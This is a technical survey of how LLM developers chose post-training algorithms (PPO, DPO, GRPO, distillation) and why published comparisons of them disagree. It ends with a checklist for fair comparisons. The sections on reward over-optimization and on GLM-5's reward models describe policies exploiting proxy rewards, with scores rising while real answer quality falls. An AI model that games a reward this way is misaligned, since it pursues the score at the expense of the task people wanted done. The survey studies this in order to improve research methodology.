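Developers of large open-weight models have largely moved from PPO and DPO to GRPO and its close relatives. GLM-5.2 is an exception, as its developers returned to using a critic for agent tasks in 2026. Developers' reports rarely test the chosen algorithm against an alternative, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

### Preference training before reasoning models

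Meta's report on Llama 2 (July 2023) describes five rounds of preference training. Meta used only rejection sampling in the first four, and in the fifth it ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling model. Win rates against ChatGPT were higher after the PPO stage, although the model had also received more training by then.

A year later, Meta trained Llama 3 with rejection sampling and then DPO. It also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Meta gave no scores for the PPO runs. The runs are also hard to interpret without knowing their settings, since Xu and colleagues found that tuning alone could more than double PPO's score on programming problems.

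The Allen Institute for AI trained Tulu 3 (November 2024) with DPO on preference pairs, then with PPO on verifiable rewards. Three months later, the institute replaced PPO with GRPO in the final stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model and got higher scores. It had also retuned the settings, so GRPO may not account for all of the improvement. The institute kept the same order for OLMo 3 (November 2025), using DPO and then a variant of GRPO.

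Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 (December 2024) with DPO for math, code and other tasks with checkable answers, then with GRPO and a reward model for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. This reverses the usual pairing of DPO with preferences and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so that pairing is only a convention.

### GRPO after DeepSeek-R1

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the DeepSeek-R1 project from DeepSeek's own reports. The company first trained R1-Zero with GRPO on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. R1 itself went through four stages:

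1. Supervised fine-tuning on a small set of worked solutions.
2. GRPO on reasoning tasks.
3. Rejection sampling to collect good responses, followed by more supervised fine-tuning.
4. GRPO again, with rule-based checks for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The last stage used one algorithm for both kinds of reward, and several developers did the same in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy-gradient algorithm that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Moonshot uses rules to score tasks with checkable answers. For general tasks, it uses generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment before giving a score. Like SAO, the algorithm ignores any token whose probability has moved too far in either direction since the token was generated. Moonshot found this essential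 for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) describes training in separate stages. The first trains reasoning using GRPO with 32 responses per prompt. Z.ai removed the KL penalty from this stage to speed up improvement. The agent stage uses only the group mean as a baseline. A general stage then trains for correctness, tone and writing quality, with rewards from fixed rules, ordinary reward models and generative reward models. Z.ai found that ordinary reward models are easy to exploit, while generative ones are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. It also adds human-written responses, because a model that learns only from model-written text tends to become wordy and formulaic.

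MiniMax trains on reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks together. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using rejection sampling to collect the supervised data and CISPO for reinforcement learning. For role-play, MiniMax uses separate preference training, with rewards based on how real users respond to the product.

Some developers skip human preferences in this stage. JetBrains trained its coding model Mellum 2 with a GRPO variant on verifiable rewards only. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt had an automatic correctness check, so the developers could avoid a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates.

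DeepSeek still used GRPO for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), training a separate specialist model for each domain with settings close to those of its earlier models. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself now judges responses against a written rubric, replacing the ordinary reward model. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a short supervised stage followed by very large-scale reinforcement learning. Each update uses 1,568 prompts with 16 responses each, or about 25,000 rollouts. Wei and colleagues found that PPO's lead over GRPO on terminal tasks had disappeared by 2,048 rollouts, so a critic might add little at Xiaomi's batch size. But Xiaomi's rollouts average more than 110,000 tokens, and longer tasks seem to favor critics. Sampling responses in groups also lets a grader compare the successful solutions to each prompt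 and reward the better ones more.

The table lists the main methods by the date of each report:

| Model | Date | Preferences (tone, helpfulness, refusals) | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | PPO | – |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Rejection sampling, then PPO | – |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Rejection sampling, then DPO | No separate stage |
| Tulu 3 | November 2024 | DPO | PPO |
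| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | GRPO | DPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | GRPO | GRPO |
| OLMo 3 | November 2025 | DPO | GRPO variant |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Policy gradient with group mean | Same |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Reinforcement learning, algorithm not named | GRPO variant; group mean for agents |
| MiniMax-M2 | May 2026 | CISPO; role-play algorithm not named | CISPO |
| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | – | GRPO variant |
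| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | GRPO with the policy as judge | GRPO |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | – | Critic with single rollouts, for agents |
| MiMo-V2.6 | October 2026 | Graders compare responses in a group | Policy gradient with groups of 16 |

### Distillation as the last stage

Training on one goal after another can erode earlier skills. Several 2026 recipes deal with this through on-policy distillation, in which the model writes responses and learns from how a stronger or more specialized teacher would have continued them. For GLM-5, the teachers are checkpoints from its own earlier stages. The training keeps the form of the GRPO update but replaces the advantage of each token with

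$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is 0.69. If the probabilities are swapped, it is −0.69. Every token gets its own signal, which is what a critic is meant to provide. No group of responses is needed, so Z.ai generates only one per prompt at this stage.

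DeepSeek-V4 replaces its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. Third-party notes on *Kimi K3* describe a similar pipeline, in which nine experts are trained by reinforcement learning and then merged by distillation.

Distillation makes it harder to credit a released model's quality to one algorithm. DeepSeek trained its specialist models with GRPO, then distilled them into the final model. Distillation can also take much less compute than reinforcement learning if a good teacher already exists. In Alibaba's Qwen3 report (May 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

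### Comparisons inside the reports

A few developers have published direct tests of their choice of algorithm. The most relevant to PPO is in the September 2025 *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 report. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on math with both GRPO and PPO. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close at λ = 1. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because PPO needed extra tuning and its critic takes memory and computation. The result supports choosing GRPO for these practical reasons more than for better performance. It also fits the evidence that bootstrapping from a poor critic does harm.

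MiniMax tested CISPO against DAPO on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for its M1 report (June 2025). CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME in half the steps. MiniMax had noticed that clipping removed rare but useful tokens, such as "wait" and "however", from later updates on the same batch, and CISPO avoids this.

The evidence for using a critic in GLM-5.2 is a comparison with GRPO by Hou and colleagues, whose two lead researchers were interns at Z.ai. Hou and colleagues also tried VAPO without their changes, and it quickly collapsed.

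DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai all ran these tests on models far smaller than the ones they released. Cost is an obvious reason. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger MiMo-V2.6 model, and repeating the run with another algorithm could cost as much again.

Z.ai also found that a small software choice could ruin a training run regardless of the algorithm. GLM-5 uses a form of attention that selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions for each token. Some fast selection routines can return slightly different positions for the same input, so the model behaves differently in generation than in training. With these routines, performance fell drastically after a few steps. Switching to a slower routine that always returns the same positions for the same input fixed the problem.

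### What closed developers have disclosed

OpenAI named PPO in the InstructGPT paper and in its November 2022 announcement of ChatGPT. Its GPT-4 report (March 2023) omits the details of the training method, although a chart labels the fine-tuned model "ppo". The announcement of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, refers only to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, checked 13 reports on large open-weight models for their training methods and found no such detail in OpenAI's report on gpt-oss.

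Anthropic used PPO in its April 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. In its constitutional AI paper that December, it replaced human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model and again used reinforcement learning. Both papers describe research models that predate Claude's first public release. The Claude model cards published through 2025 mention training on human and AI feedback but do not name the algorithm.

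Google has disclosed more about its open-weight Gemma models than about Gemini. It trained the first Gemma models (February 2024) with a variant of REINFORCE and a KL penalty. For Gemma 3 (March 2025), it used several methods of its own, including BOND, which trains a policy to imitate the best of several samples. The Gemini 2.5 report (2025) mentions verifiable rewards and generative reward models but does not name an algorithm.

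Most of these disclosures are at least a year old, and none reveals which algorithms trained the closed models of late 2026.

### Why adoption is weak evidence

Developers can rule out a critic because it needs too much memory, before they compare results. Xiaomi's larger model has 1.02 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, a critic of the same size would need about 16 terabytes, which would fill more than 200 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each. A smaller critic, like InstructGPT's, would avoid most of this memory use, but a team would have to build and test it.

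Available software also shapes the choice. Pan traced seven open-source training frameworks and found that only 37 of 1,598 general reinforcement learning methods published between January 2025 and June 2026 had been added to any of them. One framework added GSPO, from the Qwen team, three days after its paper appeared, and all seven now include it. Teams using these frameworks can switch to GSPO by changing a setting, but they would have to implement most other methods themselves. Of the included methods, 41% had been tested on policies of at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the others. Large companies can run such tests more easily, so their methods may spread faster than equally good ones from small groups.

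Pan cautions that including a method in a framework does not mean anyone uses it. Only four of the 13 reports name one of the seven frameworks, and most of the others describe in-house systems. Software availability therefore probably affects smaller teams more than the largest developers.

Developers also copy one another. GLM-5's reasoning stage uses IcePop, a rule for discarding mismatched tokens that came from the team behind the Ring-1T model. Published experiments influence adoption too. One widely used framework added CISPO in a commit named after Khatri and colleagues' sweep. If ten companies adopt GRPO after one successful release, their choices therefore don't count as ten independent tests of it. A change within one company can be more informative. Z.ai, for example, moved from group averages in GLM-5 to a critic in GLM-5.2, although the two models may differ in other ways.

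The largest gap in the record is information about failures. Pan looked for 13 widely included methods in the 13 model reports and found only two cases in which developers said they had tried one and dropped it. MiniMax dropped DAPO's higher clipping bound, and the Ring-1T team dropped a correction for differences between the generation and training software. Users of the frameworks also report few failures. Of 7,075 public discussion threads, Pan found 48 that described a failed training run, and 23 of those did not identify a cause. DeepSeek's R1 report is unusual in describing two abandoned attempts, one to reward individual reasoning steps and one to use tree search. If other developers tried PPO with a well-trained critic, their reports would usually not show whether they gave up or found it better but too expensive.

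## Why published comparisons disagree

Published comparisons of PPO with simpler methods often contradict one another because experiments on the same algorithms differ in training and measurement. For example, experimenters vary in how thoroughly they tune each method, and a different judge or checkpoint can reverse a ranking without any change to the training.

### Different experiments under the same names

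Published comparisons can disagree because they use the same name for different methods. Spangher and colleagues rank DPO among the best, but their version collects new preferences throughout training, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset. Online training usually helps, so calling their version DPO makes ordinary DPO look better than it is. The name PPO is just as imprecise, because the parameter λ changes how much the updates depend on the critic.

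Uneven tuning usually favors the method the experimenters worked on most. On introductory programming problems, tuning alone raised Xu and colleagues' PPO from well below iterative DPO to well above it, so a group that stopped at the first version would have published the opposite conclusion.

Giving every method the same tuning budget also tends to favor simple methods, which have fewer settings to tune. Spangher and colleagues allowed each algorithm 27 combinations of settings, enough to cover most of what REINFORCE has to tune but not PPO's longer list. They acknowledge that concentrating on one algorithm might give better results. Their test is fair for a developer limited to 27 runs, but it doesn't show how well PPO can do with more tuning.

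Batch size can also change which method performs better. Wei and colleagues found that PPO outperformed GRPO with small batches and underperformed it with large ones, so studies that use different batch sizes can reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

Reinforcement learning tends to look weak on hard tasks when the model is small, because small models rarely produce a correct answer to learn from. In Xu and colleagues' programming experiments, PPO helped the largest model most and did not help the smallest. Model size can also change a ranking through superficial differences such as answer formatting, which accounted for most of SimPO's rise from worst to best in Li's sweep.

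The type of reward determines how long further optimization keeps helping. When the reward is for passing thorough tests, optimizing harder usually keeps improving the model. A learned reward model is accurate only up to a point, and optimizing past that point makes the answers worse. Verifiable rewards therefore tend to favor strong optimizers such as PPO. This may partly explain why PPO's lead over DPO was much larger on programming contests than on dialogue.

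### Reward over-optimization

Reward over-optimization occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. Measuring it with human labels is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. The researchers labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, either with PPO or by picking the best of $n$ responses, and checked the results with the gold model.

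The gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Suppose a PPO run has $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ (invented values), and a rival method's best score is 1.5. PPO scores 1.45 at a KL divergence of 4, 1.79 at 20 and 0.79 at 100. PPO therefore wins if the experimenters stop training near the peak and loses if they stop too early or too late.

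In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the two runs that began joining words together were far past the peak, with KL divergences of around 50 and 85.

DPO's performance follows a curve similar to PPO's, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the PPO formula fit them well. With a weak KL penalty, most runs peaked after seeing only a quarter of the data. DPO results reported after one or two full passes over the data may therefore come from well past the peak.

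Model size affected over-optimization differently in PPO and DPO-style training. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With DPO-style methods, the 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it. This is likely because a DPO policy also acts as its own reward model, so enlarging it improves both, whereas Gao and colleagues enlarged only the policy.

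The position of the peak also depends on the preference data. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Two studies of the same algorithm can therefore disagree only because one had more labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the permitted KL divergence as separate budgets, and points out that earlier research often takes the reward model as given.

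### Comparing whole curves

A single checkpoint doesn't show where a method is on its curve of quality against KL divergence, so a fair comparison needs several checkpoints and several values of β. Plotting this curve for each method shows its peak quality and how far the policy had to move to reach it. Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training this way, so their result doesn't depend on when the runs stopped.

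Gao and colleagues warn that equal KL divergence does not mean equal optimization when the methods differ. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 when it picks the best of 1,000 responses. PPO needs a far larger divergence to raise the reward by as much, partly because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. Best-of-$n$ would therefore look clearly better at a low KL divergence, but PPO eventually reached a higher gold score. Finding out which method can produce the better model requires comparing their peak scores, because a comparison at matched KL divergence only measures how efficiently each method changes the policy.

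In the same experiments, a stronger KL penalty had almost the same effect as stopping earlier. It did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence, although the researchers suspect that this depends on PPO's settings. If the result holds elsewhere, tuning β for one method while using only the final checkpoint of another gives the first an advantage, because tuning β is much like choosing when to stop training.

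Comparisons can also depend on how a study chooses checkpoints. Ahmadian and colleagues report win rates for the checkpoint with the highest reward on test prompts, as scored by the reward model used in training. This rule can select a checkpoint even after quality has started to fall, and the risk is greatest for the methods that optimize the reward best. DPO's training statistics are no better for choosing a checkpoint, since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that neither its loss nor its accuracy on preference pairs was closely related to win rate within a given model size.

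### Judges that prefer long answers

Language models that act as judges tend to rate longer answers higher. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted one GPT-4 model to be more or less wordy and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The wordy answers had a win rate of 64.3%, and the concise ones 22.9%. They then fitted a statistical model to the judge's choices to estimate the win rates if both answers were equally long. The estimates were 51.6% for the wordy answers and 41.9% for the concise ones.

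Evaluations biased toward longer answers favor any method that produces them. In Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue test, DPO's replies were more than six times as long as PPO's. Datasets can also set different length limits for PPO and DPO. In the Reddit summarization data, the human-written summaries have at most 53 tokens, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* limits PPO's summaries to the same length, while the preference pairs used for DPO contain summaries of up to 169 tokens.

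Correcting for length can also hide real improvements. In the same summarization experiments, PPO's win rate rose with the length of its summaries, either because the judge favors long summaries or because longer ones cover the post better. Readers can see how much of a lead comes from length if a paper reports the raw win rate, the length-corrected win rate and the average length.

### Two opposite results on the same dialogues

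The clearest contradiction concerns the HH dialogues. Ahmadian and colleagues found PPO the worst of eight methods with Llama-7B, and Xu and colleagues found it the best of five with Llama-2-7B. Both groups asked GPT-4 to compare each model's replies with the ones that labelers had preferred:

| | Ahmadian and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against preferred replies | 32.0% wins | 57 wins, 21 ties, 22 losses |
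| DPO against preferred replies | 61.9% wins | 55 wins, 21 ties, 24 losses |
| Prompts judged | 1,000 | 100 |
| PPO responses per batch | 2,048 | 512 |
| PPO updates per batch | 2 | 4 |
| Passes over the prompts | 2 | 5 |
| PPO learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| λ | Not stated | 1 |
| Average length of PPO replies | 16.5 tokens | Not reported; limit of 256 |

The two studies largely agree about DPO but not about PPO. With ties counted as half a win, DPO's win rate in Xu and colleagues' test was 65.5% and PPO's was 67.5%. Ahmadian and colleagues measured 61.9% for DPO, which is within sampling error of the first study's result, but 32.0% for PPO, which is less than half. The difference left to explain is PPO's low win rate in Ahmadian and colleagues' study.

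Several differences between the studies can't explain the gap. GPT-4 judged replies in both by almost the same criterion, helpfulness. The base models are similar, and on the SafeRLHF data Xu and colleagues found PPO more helpful than DPO with both the original Llama and Llama 2. Larger batches can't explain PPO's better results in Xu and colleagues' study, because Ahmadian and colleagues used larger ones. Xu and colleagues' PPO also beat DPO on HH with batches of only 64 responses and without any of their three improvements.

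The results most likely disagree because of differences in λ. Bootstrapping at a lower λ probably hurt Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO, since their REINFORCE with a critic, which is close to PPO at λ = 1, scored 20 points higher. Xu and colleagues' PPO didn't bootstrap at all, so in this respect it was closer to Ahmadian and colleagues' REINFORCE than to their PPO.

This would account for about 20 points of DPO's 30-point lead over PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' study. Reply length may account for some of the other 10. REINFORCE with a critic produced replies averaging 39 tokens, well under half the length of DPO's. But RLOO beat DPO with replies of 61 tokens, so DPO's extra length can't have been decisive in every case.

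The amount of training could also matter. If each pass covered the whole dataset, Ahmadian and colleagues made about 220 updates, while Xu and colleagues made more than 6,000 at ten times the learning rate. A critic that starts with poor predictions has far fewer updates in which to improve in the shorter run. Short training alone can't explain the disagreement, since RLOO did well with the same number of updates and learning rate.

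The equal values of β may also be misleading, because the strength of the KL penalty depends on the spread of the reward model's scores, and each group used its own reward model. Xu and colleagues found that doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's reward on HH from 0.718 to 0.629, close to DPO's 0.611. In Ahmadian and colleagues' study, however, all the online methods shared one reward model and one β, so a strong penalty could explain the disagreement only if it hurt PPO more than the others.

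None of this explains why PPO's replies shrank to 16.5 tokens. Yuan and colleagues later showed that bootstrapping from a badly initialized critic can shorten long chains of reasoning, but nobody has tested whether that happened here. Rerunning Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO at several values of λ and reporting the reply lengths would test this directly. Reply lengths from Xu and colleagues would also help, because their PPO may have won partly by producing longer replies.

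### Advantage normalization

The studies also disagree about rescaling each batch of advantages. Xu and colleagues found that it made PPO work on programming problems, but Qi and colleagues found that it let the advantages grow during training and made the model overfit.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the mean and standard deviation are noisy when calculated from small batches. That would make the rescaling less likely to help with small batches, but it helped Xu and colleagues, who used batches of only 64 responses, and hurt Qi and colleagues, who collected 1,024 responses at a time and split them into four parts.

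The larger rewards in Xu and colleagues' study may explain some of the difference. But Gao and colleagues note that Adam, a standard optimizer, largely cancels the effect of multiplying the loss by a constant, so making the reward ten times larger changes the policy's updates less than expected.

The stage of training better explains the disagreement. Qi and colleagues trained on 1,460 problems until the model solved nearly all of them. Suppose every response in a batch is correct, and the critic's predictions are too high by 0.01 for half of the tokens and too low by 0.01 for the rest. The true advantages are zero, but rescaling turns the tiny estimated ones into 1 and −1, so the critic's errors produce a full-size update. Xu and colleagues' model still failed most of the harder programming problems, so its batches contained real differences between good and bad programs.

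Two other results fit this account. Qi and colleagues gained only modestly from dropping the rescaling on a set of 40,300 problems, which their model had not finished learning. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding it raised the reward on HH only slightly. So the rescaling seems most useful while a task is still hard and most harmful when the model has almost nothing left to learn from its training set.

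### Gains from meaningless rewards

Automatic checkers avoid the problems of judges, but a higher score still doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct and 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded. Meaningless rewards brought little or no gain on Llama and OLMo models.

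The researchers attribute much of the effect to the Qwen model's existing tendency to solve problems by writing Python code, even though it couldn't run the code. Its answers were more accurate when they included code, and training with random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to more than 90%.

Random rewards are unrelated to the responses, so they should have no effect on average. But GRPO's clipping restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which shifts the policy toward responses it already tends to produce. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

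Many algorithm comparisons use Qwen math models, so a method with clipping may score higher than one without it only because it strengthens a useful behavior faster. The experiments on training with wrong answers alone have the same weakness, since their success on Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not carry over to other models. Testing each algorithm on a second model family and with random rewards would show how much of a gain depends on the reward.

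### Too few seeds

Many comparisons report one training run per method and test it on a few dozen problems. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested published reasoning models repeatedly with different random seeds. On small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, the standard deviation of a model's score was 5 to 15 points. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. When they standardized the testing, most of the reinforcement learning methods they examined produced much smaller gains than originally reported.

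That noise comes from sampling the answers, and averaging many attempts at each problem reduces it. Qi and colleagues averaged 32 attempts, which would reduce a standard deviation of 5 points to about 0.9. But averaging doesn't measure how much retraining the model would change the result. In Li's sweep, two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

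Software can hide variation between seeds. The data-order bug in Li's sweep arose because PyTorch's tool for distributing training data uses a seed of 0 unless the programmer sets another. Identical results across seeds can therefore be a sign of this bug rather than of stability.

A rough formula gives the number of training runs each method needs. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $D$ points at the usual 5% significance level takes about

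$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{D^2}$$

runs per method. With $s = 2$, detecting a 4-point difference takes at least four runs per method, a 2-point difference 16, and a 1-point difference 64. Li states that five seeds were enough to detect differences of one point with 80% probability, but the variation in that sweep was about two points. A paper with one or two seeds can establish a large failure or a large gain, but not a lead of a point or two.

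### What a fair comparison needs

A reader can check any new comparison against this list:

1. **Methods.** The paper gives the source of the responses, the baseline, λ, the clipping range, the updates per batch and the KL penalty for every method.
2. **Starting point.** All methods start from the same model and use the same preference data or checker. If extra human labels or supervised training went to only one method, the paper says so.
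3. **Tuning.** The paper lists every setting it tried. Each method's best value lies inside the range tested, since a best value at the edge suggests that the search stopped too soon. Rival methods roughly match their published scores on a familiar task.
4. **Batch size and cost.** The experiment uses at least two batch sizes, several times apart, and reports both rollouts and GPU-hours.
5. **Checkpoints.** The paper plots quality against KL divergence for several values of β. It chooses checkpoints by the same rule for every method, on prompts that it doesn't use for the final test, and with a measure other than the training reward.
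6. **Judging.** The judge sees each pair in both orders. The paper reports average lengths, win rates with and without a length correction, and agreement with people.
7. **Models.** The ranking holds in at least two model families and at two sizes. Math experiments include a run with random rewards.
8. **Noise.** The number of training seeds is large enough for the difference claimed, and small benchmarks use many attempts per problem.

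Few papers meet all of these conditions, but a result is more convincing when the flaws favor the losing method than when they favor the winner. On the SafeRLHF data, for example, PPO was more helpful and safer than DPO even though DPO started from a model with extra training on safe answers. A lead smaller than the variation between seeds is not evidence for either method, however careful the rest of the experiment is.
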